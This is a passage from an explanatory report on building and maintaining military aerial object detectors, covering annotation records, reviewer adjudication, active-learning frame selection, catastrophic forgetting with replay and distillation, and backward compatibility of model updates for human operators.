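Programmes are most likely to leave out the last two entries, because the detector can train without them. *Attune* (2026), a tool for people who supervise robots, records certainty in more detail. Its operators annotate their own shifts of attention afterwards, and the tool keeps ratings of both their confidence and the clarity of their memory. The memory rating would suit an after-action review, where a soldier can be quite sure of something but remember it badly.

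The last field matters because people tend to agree with a machine's suggestion. A reviewer who accepts a box already marked "tank" gives a less independent opinion than one who names the vehicle on an unmarked image. Without this field, nobody can tell the two kinds of label apart once they are in the same dataset.

Later evidence should go into the record as a new entry, leaving the old one in place. If a strike video shows that a labeled tank was inflatable, engineers can then search for other labels from the same tree line and week, and correct any that are also wrong.

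### Second reviews and their cost

In a careful programme, a second reviewer labels the doubtful images without seeing the first answer, and a senior analyst settles any disagreements, a step called adjudication. The senior analyst needs the option of answering "can't tell", which turns the object into an ignore region. Otherwise the analyst would have to guess, and the guess would look as reliable as any other label in the dataset.

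Majority voting is a poor substitute when reviewers differ in skill. Suppose an expert says "tank" for 90% of tanks and 10% of other vehicles, while each of two novices says it for 70% of tanks and 30% of other vehicles. Both novices call a shape a tank and the expert disagrees. If tanks and other vehicles are equally common, the odds that it is a tank are:

(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.6

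That is a chance of about 38%, so the two-to-one vote is wrong more often than not. Li and colleagues build on a method by Dawid and Skene that estimates each annotator's reliability from the answers themselves. It starts with a guess at the true labels, scores each annotator against that guess, uses the scores to improve the guess, and repeats. The calculation above assumes that the reviewers err independently, which they don't if both novices saw the same box marked "tank".

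Experience also helps against deception. Whitworth expected clever adversaries to "confound some of the training data", but he told reporters he trusted veterans with 10 to 40 years of experience to notice quickly and have the model recalibrated, according to GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*.

Those veterans' time is scarce. Again using illustrative numbers, checking 1,000 corrections a second time at 20 seconds each would take about five and a half hours. If reviewers disagree on a tenth of them and a senior analyst needs three minutes for each disagreement, that would take another five hours from someone whose job is to produce intelligence.

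In August 2024, Whitworth said labeling is "a little bit different than the ordinary process" of building structured observations, the standard records in which NGA's analysts catalogue what they see. Breaking Defense's *‘Success begets challenges’* quotes the admiral as saying that if he made analysts give up 15% of their day for labeling, "they're going to have a problem". That would be 72 minutes of an eight-hour day. A note that a depot holds six tanks may fully answer a commander's question, but it doesn't show a detector which pixels belong to the tanks. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists better conversion of structured observations into labels and more feedback from analysts to models among the agency's aims. Conversion would spare analysts from recording the same tanks twice, provided the original note can be tied to an exact image and position.

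The agency also hired contractors to label data, under a contract that GovCIO Media put at $700 million. Contractors can correct boxes and label ordinary trucks, which leaves analysts the cases that need their knowledge. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) proposes labeling such a case if the expected gain in the model's performance, divided by the cost of the label, exceeds a set threshold. Its example is a rare surveillance aircraft, half hidden on a desert airstrip, that the model misclassified as a cargo plane. The expected gain is high because the model got it wrong and its training data included few like it. The cost is also high, since an expert may need some time to identify the aircraft.

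## Choosing which frames to annotate

Ranking frames by expected gain per unit of labeling effort is sensible, but nobody knows how much a frame will improve the detector until someone has labeled it and engineers have retrained the detector. Labeling every frame isn't feasible. A drone that films 30 frames a second for ten hours records 1.08 million frames, and at an illustrative 20 seconds a frame, one annotator would need 6,000 hours, or about three working years, to label them. Wildlife agencies have the same problem. Wang, Yu and colleagues report in *Unsupervised Selective Labeling for Semi‐Supervised Aerial Imagery Recognition* that aerial surveys collect imagery faster than people can annotate it when the results are needed soon after the flight.

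Most of those 6,000 hours would be wasted because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Keeping one frame every ten seconds reduces the number to 3,600 and removes most of the duplicates, but many of the remaining frames will show empty fields or trucks that the detector already finds easily. Active learning uses an algorithm to select the images whose labels should improve the model most.

### The algorithm

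1. Annotators label a small random set of frames, L, and engineers train a detector on it. The other frames form the unlabeled pool, U.
2. The detector runs on every frame in U, and the software gives each frame a score that estimates how useful its label would be.
3. The software picks a batch, S, of as many frames as the annotators can handle in one round.
4. Annotators label the batch.
5. Engineers move S from U to L, retrain the detector and go back to step 2, until the labeling budget runs out.

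*Portable Active Learning for Object Detection* (2026) writes step 5 for round r as:

L(r+1) = L(r) ∪ S(r)

U(r+1) = U(r) − S(r)

In a fielded programme, the current detector and its training data take the place of step 1, and new sorties keep refilling the pool.

Steps 2 and 3 need separate rules. If the software selects the 20 frames with the highest scores, they may all show the same truck in the same second.

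### Four kinds of score

Uncertainty is the most common basis for a score. For a detection with confidence p, the entropy in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy peaks at 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The tank that the detector marked "truck" at 0.71 has an entropy of 0.87 bits, so its frame would probably rank high. If a detector spreads its probability over several classes, the software sums −p log₂ p over all of them.

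A high entropy can mean that the training data included too few objects like this one, which a label would help to fix. It can also mean that the object is a smudge that no annotator could name. Comparing several models helps to tell these cases apart. Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, trained six detectors independently and measured their disagreement as mutual information:

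Mutual information = H(average of the models' p) − average of the models' H(p)

Suppose two models both give a shape a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.5, and the entropy of the average and of each model's output is 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. If one model gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but each model's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. The two models have learned different rules from the same data, and a label could show which is right. The drawback is that several detectors must run over the whole pool. *Box-Level Class-Balanced Sampling for Active Object Detection* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses less computation by running one detector and comparing its output on an image with its output on altered copies.

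Neither measure prevents near-duplicates. Zhang, Zumbrun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Assisted Active Learning for Object Detection Annotation*, note that the most uncertain frames tend to come from the same area, the same sensor conditions or very similar targets. Diversity methods choose frames that differ from one another. A neural network turns each frame into a list of numbers called an embedding, which places similar-looking frames close together. In core-set selection, the software repeatedly picks the frame farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. Haussmann and colleagues multiplied that distance by the frame's uncertainty, so a frame had to be both uncertain and unlike those already chosen to rank high.

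The last kind of score favours rare classes. Liao and colleagues found that uncertain boxes in everyday photographs belonged mostly to the commonest class, people, because an early detector finds little else. They corrected for this with:

Score = uncertainty × e^(−share ÷ σ)

Here "share" is the predicted class's estimated share of all objects, and a smaller σ favours rare classes more strongly. With σ at 1, as in the experiments, a hypothetical truck with an uncertainty of 0.9 scores 0.49 if trucks make up 60% of objects. A missile launcher with an uncertainty of 0.6 scores 0.59 if launchers make up 2%, so the launcher ranks higher. This weighting raised the detector's mean average precision (average precision averaged over the classes) by 0.5 to 0.7 points out of 100. But the formula has to use the predicted class, so a launcher mistaken for a truck gets the truck's low weight.

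### From boxes to frames

An image classifier gives one answer per image, so the entropy of that answer can serve as the image's score. A detector may draw 40 boxes in a frame or none, and annotators usually label whole frames, so the software has to combine the box scores somehow. The choice matters a great deal, as these illustrative frames show (entropies in bits):

| Frame | Boxes | Sum | Average | Maximum |
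|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten at 0.95 | 2.86 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| B | One at 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | Ten at 0.95, one at 0.5 | 3.86 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| D | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each box at 0.95 carries only 0.29 bits, but ten of them add up to more than the single doubtful box in frame B. Summing therefore ranks a depot full of obvious trucks above one strange shape under a tree. Taking the maximum or averaging reverses that order, but averaging also ranks frame C far below frame B, although C holds an equally doubtful object. Element 84 had this problem with its aerial imagery, where large numbers of low scores could mask the interesting ones.

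With the maximum, however, a single odd reflection can put a frame at the top of the queue. Zhang and colleagues compromise by averaging only the most uncertain boxes in each frame, for example the top ten. Frame D scores zero under every rule, whether it shows an empty field or a tank that the detector missed.

Summing also increases the labeling work. *The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning* (2024) describes an experiment on driving data in which summed entropy tended to select the frames with the most objects first. These frames seemed to help training most, but annotators had to draw more boxes for them. Yamani (2024), in *Active Learning for Single-Stage Object Detection in UAV Images*, points out that budgets counted in images favor crowded frames and hide the extra labeling work they require.

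### NVIDIA's driving experiments

Haussmann and colleagues, most of whom worked at the chip maker NVIDIA, measured this trade-off in 2020. They had 847,000 labeled driving images for training and 33,000 for testing. They trained their six detectors on 100,000 random images, used different scores to choose 200,000 more, and retrained. The results below are mean average precision on a 100-point scale, averaged over several object sizes.

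| Selection | Score | Boxes, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.36 | 3.70 |
| Box entropy, summed | 75.71 | 7.11 |
| Disagreement, maximum | 75.30 | 4.77 |
| Disagreement, average | 74.86 | 6.03 |

Selecting images by summed entropy gained 2.35 points over random selection, but the selected images contained 92% more boxes. Selecting by the maximum disagreement in each image gained 1.94 points with 29% more boxes, which Haussmann and colleagues considered the best trade-off. Their average score covers every position in the image, including empty road, so it behaves much like a sum and also favours crowded scenes.

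They also measured the effect of adding diversity, using a batch of 10,000 images. Random selection scored 69.70, and selecting the most uncertain images scored 70.38. The best combination of uncertainty and diversity scored 71.33, though two of the ten combinations they tried did slightly worse than uncertainty alone.

Over several rounds, active learning's lead over random selection shrank from 3.2 points at 300,000 images to 2.0 at 500,000 and 0.3 at 700,000. Some of this shrinkage was unavoidable, because by then both methods had taken most of the same pool. A variant could also pick images already in the training set, and so show the detector its hardest examples more than once. It scored 73.2 in the last round, against 69.5 for ordinary active learning, and needed labels for only 402,000 different images.

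A second experiment was closer to what a military programme faces. The team had two million unlabeled night-time images and wanted a better detector for people and bicycles in the dark. Eight detectors scored the images, and the software selected the top 19,000. Human experts picked another 19,000 by hand. The annotation times for the two sets were within 5% of each other.

On test images from both sets, the algorithm's choices raised average precision for bicycles by 5.94 points and the experts' choices raised it by 1.36. This comparison favors the algorithm, because it had picked half of the test images. On the test images that the experts had picked, the algorithm's choices raised average precision by 3.18 points for bicycles and 1.35 for people, and the experts' choices raised it by 2.28 and 1.28. So the algorithm did somewhat better on bicycles and about equally well on people, and the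 experts didn't have to search for frames. Haussmann and colleagues noticed that the experts often chose long runs of frames from one video, which may explain some of the difference. They did not include a random selection in this test, so we can't tell from it how much either method gained over chance.

### Satellite and aerial images

*Active Learning Meets Foundation Models* (Burges, Ambrozio Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared selection methods on five sets of satellite and aerial images. The team, from TU Wien and the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, started with very few labels, as a programme would with a new kind of target.

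Their own method gets a second opinion from Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that outlines objects without naming them. The software matches each of the detector's boxes to an outline and computes:

Uncertainty = 1 − (2 × confidence × match) ÷ (confidence + match)

The uncertainty is high if either the confidence or the match is low. For example, a box with a confidence of 0.9 but a match of 0.3 has an uncertainty of 0.55, so a badly placed box counts as doubtful even when the confidence in its class is high. The software averages the uncertainties over each frame and keeps six times as many frames as the annotators can label. From these, it selects the frames whose objects look most varied.

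With 300 labeled images from DIOR, a satellite and aerial benchmark with 20 classes, the detector reached these scores:

| Selection | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Random | 4.0 |
| Summed entropy | 1.3 |
| Uncertainty from boxes and outlines | 5.4 |
| The same, followed by diversity | 10.7 |

Selecting frames by summed entropy did worse than random selection on all five datasets when labels were few. The confidence scores of a detector trained on a handful of images are unreliable, so ranking frames by them can be worse than ignoring them. Most of the gain from the best method came from choosing diverse frames. But even a detector that scores 10.7 out of 100 is very poor, and these results are weak evidence about a fielded model trained on thousands of labels.

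Burges and colleagues also had eight geography experts label images for 50 minutes each. Detectors trained on their labels reached an average precision of 0.34 with the new system and 0.28 with random selection. The new system also gave the experts better starting boxes. They accepted about 52 on average, compared with 13 in the random group, so the higher precision can't be attributed to the choice of images alone.

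Zhang and colleagues, with support from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, refined this approach and raised the DIOR score to 11.3. Their figures for random selection and summed entropy are identical to those of Burges and colleagues at every budget, so they don't independently confirm that entropy can do worse than random selection.

If single objects are selected instead of whole frames, annotators can label a doubtful truck without also labeling the ten obvious ones around it. *Active-SAOOD* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on DOTA, a benchmark of 2,806 aerial images with 188,282 labeled objects. Its selection score combines uncertainty about the object's class, box and orientation with rarity and variety. The method favours fairly easy objects in the early rounds, because a batch of only the hardest ones can make training unstable.

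With 1% of the objects labeled, the same detector scored 30.24 with selected objects and 20.94 with random ones. With 10% labeled, the gap narrowed to 57.90 against 55.06. Lin and colleagues also repeated the 1% experiment five times, which is more informative:

| Selection, 1% labeled | Worst run | Mean | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.42 | 16.46 | 24.03 |
| Selected | 25.52 | 27.35 | 30.24 |

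The 30.24 figure was therefore the best of five runs. Comparing the means is fairer, and it puts selection slightly further ahead, by about 11 points. The worst selected run also beat the best random run, which matters to a programme that can afford to label only once.

Results on drone images are also encouraging. Yamani's method used 25% of the images in a drone dataset and came within 0.02 of the average precision (on a scale from 0 to 1) of a detector trained on all of them. Those images held 32% of the labeled objects, so the method probably saved annotators closer to two-thirds of their time than three-quarters.

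### Where random selection did as well

On HRSC2016, a set of satellite images of ships, random selection scored 47.79, better than every method Burges and colleagues tried except their own new one, which scored 50.52. Liao and colleagues found that two leading methods for choosing whole images couldn't beat random selection on Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, when they measured annotation effort by the number of boxes. Outside detection, *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (2025) reports that active learning improves image classification by only 1–4% over random selection and takes a lot of computing. It recommends that developers first try altering the images they have already labeled and training on unlabeled ones.

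The benefit of a carefully chosen first batch can also disappear after a few rounds of annotation. In *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models*, Mirzaee, Fallah Estalkhzir and Mohammadi (2026) chose a varied first batch of 50 images from NWPU VHR-10, a set of 800 aerial images. The detector scored 43.8, against 37.2 for a random first batch. Both versions used the same uncertainty method from the second round on, and by the fifth their scores were nearly equal, at 56.9 and 56.4. Choosing the first batch carefully is therefore useful if the detector has to be fielded quickly.

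In Element 84's tests on aerial imagery, active learning had a small advantage over random selection where most pieces of a scene contained a good mix of cars and background. The advantage was large where cars were sparse and a random piece was likely to be all background. Raw drone footage is usually closer to the sparse case. Haussmann and colleagues point out that the images in research datasets have already been chosen as worth labeling. Random selection works better on them than it would on ten hours of video of empty fields, so benchmarks may understate how much active learning can help a military programme.

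These experiments may also overstate the benefit of choosing uncertain frames because most of them replace the annotator with a file of existing labels, so every query returns a correct label. Uncertain frames are often dark, blurred or partly hidden, and Haussmann and colleagues acknowledge that their night images were hard for people as well as for detectors. Annotators will probably produce more wrong labels from a queue of such frames than from a random one, and even a senior analyst will probably have to mark more objects "can't tell".

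Small differences in score between selection methods are weak evidence that either one is better. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review, notes that the reported performance of random selection varies by as much as 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings, and calls for repeated random runs as a minimum standard. *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues, 2025) scored five selection methods on 100 different test subsets of one set of driving images and found that their ranking changed substantially from subset to subset. A programme that picks a method for its score on summer desert imagery could easily have picked a different one if it had tested on winter imagery.

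### Confident mistakes never reach the queue

All the scores based on confidence have a serious flaw, which is that they give low priority to errors the detector makes with high confidence. Suppose a detector marks an inflatable decoy as a tank with a confidence of 0.97. The entropy is 0.19 bits, so the frame goes near the bottom of the queue. Nobody labels it, so the next version trains without the correction and marks the next decoy as a tank just as confidently.

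Choosing frames by uncertainty can fail badly when a model is confident but wrong. The Air Force's experimental target recognition model was about 90% confident on an unfamiliar overhead view, but mostly wrong. A detection at 0.9 confidence has an entropy of 0.47 bits, while one at 0.5 has 1 bit. In a pool that mixed both views, doubtful detections from the familiar oblique view would therefore have ranked higher, and annotators would have labeled the view that the model already handled well. More generally, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues state that uncertainty indicates a useful image only if the model estimates it accurately.

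Adding more models only partly helps. If all six detectors learned from the same wrong labels, they may all give the decoy 0.97, in which case their mutual information will be zero. Selecting diverse frames works better when the mistakes occur in images that look new, such as the overhead view or a first batch of jungle footage. It helps little with a good decoy, because an object built to look like a tank will also lie close to real tanks in the embedding.

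The design of some methods makes the problem worse. Burges and colleagues' system proposes only images with objects that both the detector and Segment Anything have found. This saves annotators from looking at empty fields, but a frame may never come up if the detector missed its only target. Mirzaee and colleagues applied a similar idea within images by removing the quarters where a pretrained model gave the weakest signs of an object. The first-round score fell from 43.8 to 29.1, below random selection, although the cut images also had fewer objects to learn from.

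Reviewers' corrections help engineers choose frames because they don't depend on the detector's score. If an analyst rejects a box that the detector scored at 0.97, engineers can put that frame at the front of the queue regardless of its entropy. Such rejections are probably the most valuable entries in the review log, but they cover only the mistakes that a reviewer noticed.

### Reserving part of the budget for random frames

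The usual answer is to spend part of the labeling budget on randomly drawn frames. *Are Candidate Models Really Needed for Active Learning?* (2026) lists this mix of uncertainty and random sampling among the strategies available to developers. Random selection does not depend on confidence, so a frame with a mistake made at 0.97 confidence is as likely to be selected as any other.

How much this finds depends on how common the mistake is. If a programme can label 1,000 frames in a round and reserves 200 of them for random selection, the odds are:

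| Frames in the pool with the mistake | Expected number among 200 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6 | 99.8% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% |

A random share of this size will almost certainly expose a common mistake but probably miss a rare one. For a 95% chance of catching a mistake that affects one frame in 1,000, annotators would need to label about 3,000 random frames. One example is usually enough to start with, though, because engineers can then search the pool for frames with similar embeddings and label those too.

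The table assumes that the frames are independent. If the 200 frames come from two sorties over the same village, they provide only as much information as a much smaller number of independent frames, so the software should first draw sorties at random and then take widely spaced frames from each. Annotators should label the frames without seeing the detector's boxes, or they may agree with its confident mistakes. Frames labeled this way can also help estimate how many targets the detector misses.

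Choosing part of a batch at random lowers accuracy for the same labeling budget. In the closest measurement, Haussmann and colleagues spent half of a batch on the images their detectors were most certain about, and the score fell from 75.30 to 74.02. Random images should reduce it less, because a whole batch of the most certain images scored only 68.01, compared with 73.36 for a random batch. If the loss is roughly proportional to the random share, making a fifth of the batch random would give up a fifth of the 1.94-point gain from active learning over random selection, or about 0.4 points. That seems a small loss for a chance to find errors in images the algorithm would never select.

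It would be higher in footage where targets are sparse, since 190 of the 200 random frames might be empty. An annotator still has to search each of them carefully, because a quick glance could miss a hidden tank that the detector also missed. Drawing more of the random frames from new regions and new sensors would make the search more productive, because the detector is more likely to make confident mistakes there, provided that the software records how likely each frame was to be chosen.

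## Retraining without losing earlier accuracy

Once annotators have labeled a batch of frames, engineers can train a new detector from scratch on the whole archive plus the batch. They can also continue training the current detector on the batch alone, which is called fine-tuning, or leave it unchanged and train a small separate detector for the season, region or sensor the batch came from.

| Strategy | Labels it needs | Cost and speed | Typical failure |
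|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch on everything | The whole archive | Slowest, and slower as the archive grows | A rare condition gets little weight among the common ones |
| Continue from the current model | The new batch | Fastest and cheapest | Forgetting |
| Train a separate model | A batch from one condition | Quick to train, but every extra model needs testing and upkeep | Somebody runs it in the wrong conditions |

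Suppose an archive holds 500,000 images, a new batch holds 2,000, and a computer can train on 100 images a second. Ten passes through the archive take about 14 hours, and ten passes through the batch take just over three minutes. But 14 hours is short compared with the week that Ukraine's Zvook team needs to record a new type of drone, so a headquarters with the archive on its servers gains little from fine-tuning on the batch alone. Fine-tuning is more tempting for a unit with one laptop near the front, which may have neither the computing power to retrain on the archive nor permission to hold it.

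### How a winter update damages summer accuracy

Suppose a detector trained mostly on summer footage finds 80% of tanks in summer and 45% in snow. Engineers fine-tune it on 2,000 winter frames, and its recall in snow rises to 75%. When they run it on the old summer frames, it finds only 50% of the tanks. (These numbers are invented.)

The model uses the same weights in every season. The retraining batch contained winter frames but no summer ones, so retraining shifted the weights to favour dark shapes on pale ground, a contrast that largely disappears in June. If the engineers tested only on winter images, they would see a 30-point improvement and might not learn until spring that the model had become less accurate in other seasons.

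Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) report a severe case of forgetting in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*. They trained a detector to find drones in thermal video, where the drones were typically 32 to 64 pixels across. They then tuned it on a second dataset, and finally on a third in which 88% of the drones were under about 16 pixels across. Mean average precision on the original dataset started at 67.3 out of 100. It was 64.0 after the second dataset, with a safeguard described below, and 6.8 after the third, with no safeguard.

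Most of the loss came in the first pass through the third dataset, which cut the score to 20.6. Further training lowered it to 1.7, long after the detector had stopped improving on the new images. Its best score on those was only 8.3, so the update left a detector that worked poorly on both old and new images. A change of season is probably much milder than this change of size, but accuracy fell so quickly here that it makes sense to test on old images after even a short update.

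### Replaying old images

The simplest remedy, called replay, is to keep some old images in the training mix:

1. Engineers save a sample of labeled images from earlier conditions.
2. Each training batch combines new images with saved ones, for example 16 winter frames and four summer frames.
3. The software adjusts the model to reduce the errors on all 20. A change that helps in snow but hurts on grass now raises the total error, so training works against it.
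4. After the update, engineers add some of the winter frames to the saved sample.

*RICO* (Neuwirth-Trapp, Bieshaar and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison for detectors. It trained a detector to find people, bicycles and vehicles in 15 kinds of imagery in sequence, including drone, thermal, night and bad-weather images. The middle column gives the final mean average precision over all 15, and the last column gives the average drop from the best earlier score on each kind of imagery.

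| Method | Final score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each kind | 49.4 | – |
| One model trained on everything together | 43.8 | – |
| Fine-tuning only | 30.6 | 19.4 |
| Fine-tuning with 1% of old images | 40.2 | 8.9 |
| Fine-tuning with 10% of old images | 43.1 | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning with 25% of old images | 43.4 | 3.4 |

One percent is about 28 images of each earlier kind. Those images closed nearly three-quarters of the gap between fine-tuning and training on all the data together. A unit could carry them on a memory stick if secrecy rules allowed it.

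Replay also made the order of the updates matter less. When Neuwirth-Trapp and colleagues rearranged the 15 kinds of imagery, the final score of plain fine-tuning varied between 30.6 and 38.3, but with 10% replay it stayed between 42.2 and 43.3. That matters to an army, which can't choose the order in which it meets snow, jungle and a new camera. However, replay made the detector learn new conditions slightly less well. With 10% replay, it scored 2.2 points below a separate model on each new kind of imagery, compared with 0.6 points for plain fine-tuning. All these runs kept the main image-processing layers frozen, so the figures may not carry over to a detector that engineers retrain throughout.

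When only a small sample of old images is replayed, the choice of images matters. In *Learning on the Fly*, Nae, Barbu and colleagues (2026) taught a small detector five classes in turn: three similar-looking ground vehicles, then drones and people. One of their methods records how many objects the detector finds in each image just after learning it. Before the next update, it checks the same images again and replays those where recall has fallen most. With 5% of old images, this method scored 83.0, against 61.2 for random replay. At 50%, random replay scored 88.7 and the selective method 87.9, so selective replay is worthwhile only when storage is tight. The drone footage came from one laboratory, which probably made the old classes easier to retain than they would be outdoors.

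Nguyen and colleagues also tried replay on their thermal detector. They saved 300 of the 148,368 original training images, with equal numbers from four size groups, and mixed in one for every four new images. With replay, the detector scored 45.1 instead of 6.8 on the original dataset, but 6.4 instead of 8.3 on the new one. They credit the equal numbers for the improvement, but they ran each version only once and never tried an unbalanced sample, so replay without balancing might have done as well. Balancing still makes sense in general, because if 2% of an archive shows snow, a random sample of 300 images will include only about six snowy ones.

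Some programmes can't keep old images. *Revisiting Generative Replay for Class Incremental Object Detection* (2025) replaces them with synthetic images from an image generator and uses the old detector to label those images. This may work for trucks, but a generator trained on few pictures of a rare launcher will probably produce poor images of it.

### Penalising departure from the old model

Another remedy needs no old images. Engineers keep a frozen copy of the old detector, run it on each new image alongside the one in training, and penalise any difference between the two outputs:

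Loss = detection error + λ × difference from the old model's output

Distillation adds a penalty, weighted by λ, that limits how much the detector changes during retraining. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning, while a very large λ prevents the detector from learning anything new. Nguyen and colleagues used distillation with λ at 1 when they trained on their second dataset, and the detector kept 95% of its original score. It is unclear how much distillation contributed to that result, because they didn't run that stage without the penalty and the second dataset was fairly similar to the first.

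In *RICO*, three published methods that rely partly on distillation scored between 30.7 and 38.5, all below replay with 1% of old images. Distillation requires the old detector to produce useful outputs on the new images, and it often can't. If a detector trained on summer images misses tanks in snow, a new detector distilled from it will learn to miss them too.

Engineers can instead penalise changes to the model's weights, especially those that mattered most for earlier data. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this would have prevented their detector's loss of accuracy, though they didn't test it. The weights had changed less during the disastrous third stage than during the second. The third dataset contained no large drones, and limiting changes to the weights would not have added the missing examples.

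### Keeping several models

Separate models had the highest score in the table above, 5.6 points ahead of one model trained on everything. That score overstates their accuracy in the field because each model was tested only on images of the kind it was trained on, as if the right model were always chosen. In the field, an operator or software has to choose which model to use.

Software can match the model to the conditions very accurately when the conditions are distinct. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) used one detector for day and another for night in simulated driving scenes, and its software distinguished day from night with nearly 100% accuracy. On the 15 kinds of imagery in *RICO*, a method that swaps small parts of one model chose the right parts more than 90% of the time.

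If the right model for the conditions finds 80% of tanks and the wrong one finds 40%, a system that chooses correctly nine times in ten has an overall recall of 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40%, or 76%. A single model that finds 77% in all conditions would be slightly better and much simpler to maintain. Covering every combination of four seasons, three sensors and two regions would take 24 separate models, and a corrected tank label might have to be used to retrain several of them. Separate models therefore make most sense where the choice is certain, as with thermal and colour cameras, because the software already has a record of which camera took the picture. Choosing a model by snow cover is less certain because the snow can melt by noon.

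### A new class makes old labels incomplete

Suppose commanders ask for a new class, a rocket launcher on a truck chassis. The archive probably contains launchers already, which annotators marked as trucks or left unmarked because their list had no such class. Those decisions were correct at the time but are wrong under the new list. If engineers add 300 labeled launchers to an archive with 400 unlabeled ones, the training data will contain more examples that train the detector to ignore launchers than to find them.

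Replaying old training images can undermine retraining by bringing back outdated labels. *Replay Consolidation with Label Propagation for Continual Object Detection* (2024) points out that a detector may have learned to treat an object as background before the object's class existed.

Training on the new images alone shifts the detector's errors to the old classes if annotators label only the launchers. According to *Symbiosis-Inspired Knowledge Distillation for Incremental Object Detection* (2026), detectors trained this way suppress unlabeled objects of the old classes or misclassify them as new classes.

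In *STAR-IOD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a detector loses on old classes when it learns new ones from satellite and aerial images. They trained a detector on ten classes from the DIOR benchmark, then on ten more using images with labels for only the new classes. Mean average precision on the old classes fell from 45.6 to 1.3. Unlabeled objects of the old classes appeared in 23.5% of the new training images, and in 57.4% in a similar test on DOTA.

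The most effective single fix was to use the old detector to add the missing labels for old classes in the new images, keeping only its more confident boxes. This alone brought the score on the old classes back up to 30.4, while distillation alone reached 8.3. The two together reached 40.7 without any replay. Most of what looked like forgetting was probably the effect of missing labels, which better annotation would have prevented.

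The old detector can't find launchers in the archive, though, because it wasn't trained to detect them. Having annotators search every image is slow. It is faster to train a rough launcher detector on the new labels, run it over the archive with a low threshold and have annotators check only its detections. *YOLO-IOD* (2025) looks for unlabeled objects with a ready-made model that can detect objects given their names. Launchers that the search misses will stay in the training data as background.

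Engineers can also record which classes the annotators looked for in each image and turn off the training penalty for all other classes, as Neuwirth-Trapp and colleagues did. Nobody has to relabel the unmarked launchers, but the detector can no longer use images where nobody looked for launchers to learn that a barn isn't one, so it may raise more false alarms. Launchers labeled "truck" still need correcting, but annotators only have to check existing boxes to find them.

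Annotators should search the entire reference test set by hand for launchers and relabel it. Until they do, every launcher that the new detector finds there will count as a false alarm, and the new detector may score below the old one even if it is more accurate.

Annotators should also look for launchers in frames from more than one season. *DuET* (2025) tested detectors on driving images where the classes and the lighting changed together. Most methods missed most cars at night when they had learned cars from sunny days, and struggled by day with trucks they had learned at night. A detector that learns launchers only from winter frames could easily miss them in summer.

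### Better on average, worse in places

An average can rise while an update breaks things that used to work. In this illustrative test of 1,000 cases, a new version raises the number of correct answers from 850 to 880:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 810 | 40 | 850 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The update corrected 70 of the old version's errors but introduced 40 new ones. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these new errors negative flips and divides them by the total number of cases to get the negative flip rate, which is 4% here (40 of 1,000). Operators may not notice negative flips that are scattered at random. But suppose 100 of the cases show snow, the old version got 85 of those right, and all 40 negative flips are among those 85. Accuracy in snow would then drop from 85% to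 45%, unless the update also fixed some snow cases.

Published averages also hide losses like this. The final detector in *STAR-IOD* averaged 39.4 over 15 classes in DOTA but scored 0.9 on helicopters, which it confused with planes. Training on all the classes together gave 36.7 for helicopters. Matching that score would have raised the average by only 2.4 points, so a programme that tracked only the average could barely notice the loss of a whole class of aircraft.

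Neuwirth-Trapp and colleagues ran a second test in which each step added a class as well as a new kind of imagery. Plain fine-tuning and 25% replay both finished with an average of 37.5. Fine-tuning lost 8.6 points on earlier imagery and replay lost only 2.2, but replay learned the newer imagery less well.

Training from scratch on all the data doesn't prevent negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that retraining on old and new data together still produces many of them. Ordinary training reduces the total error without controlling which cases the model gets wrong. Negative flips were defined for classifiers, which give one answer per image. For a detector, engineers would have to match both versions' boxes to the same labeled targets, then count the targets that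 only the old version found. They would also have to count new false alarms separately.

### When a better detector makes the team worse

Operators learn where a detector fails. An operator who knows that it confuses tanks with sheds will check every shed and stop checking where the detector has always been right. Installing an update can immediately make that knowledge wrong by changing where the detector fails.

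Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with a game. Paid online workers had to decide whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could also buy the correct answer, but then they earned nothing that round. Always accepting the advice earned nothing on average, because 0.8 × 4 equals 0.2 × 16. To make money, workers had to learn when the AI was wrong, for example on blue squares.

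After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors, so the AI might still fail on small blue squares but no longer on large ones, and their teams did better. For others, the update also introduced errors on objects the AI used to get right. These workers kept accepting its advice on those objects, and each new mistake cost as much as four correct answers earned, so their teams did worse than teams whose AI had never been updated.

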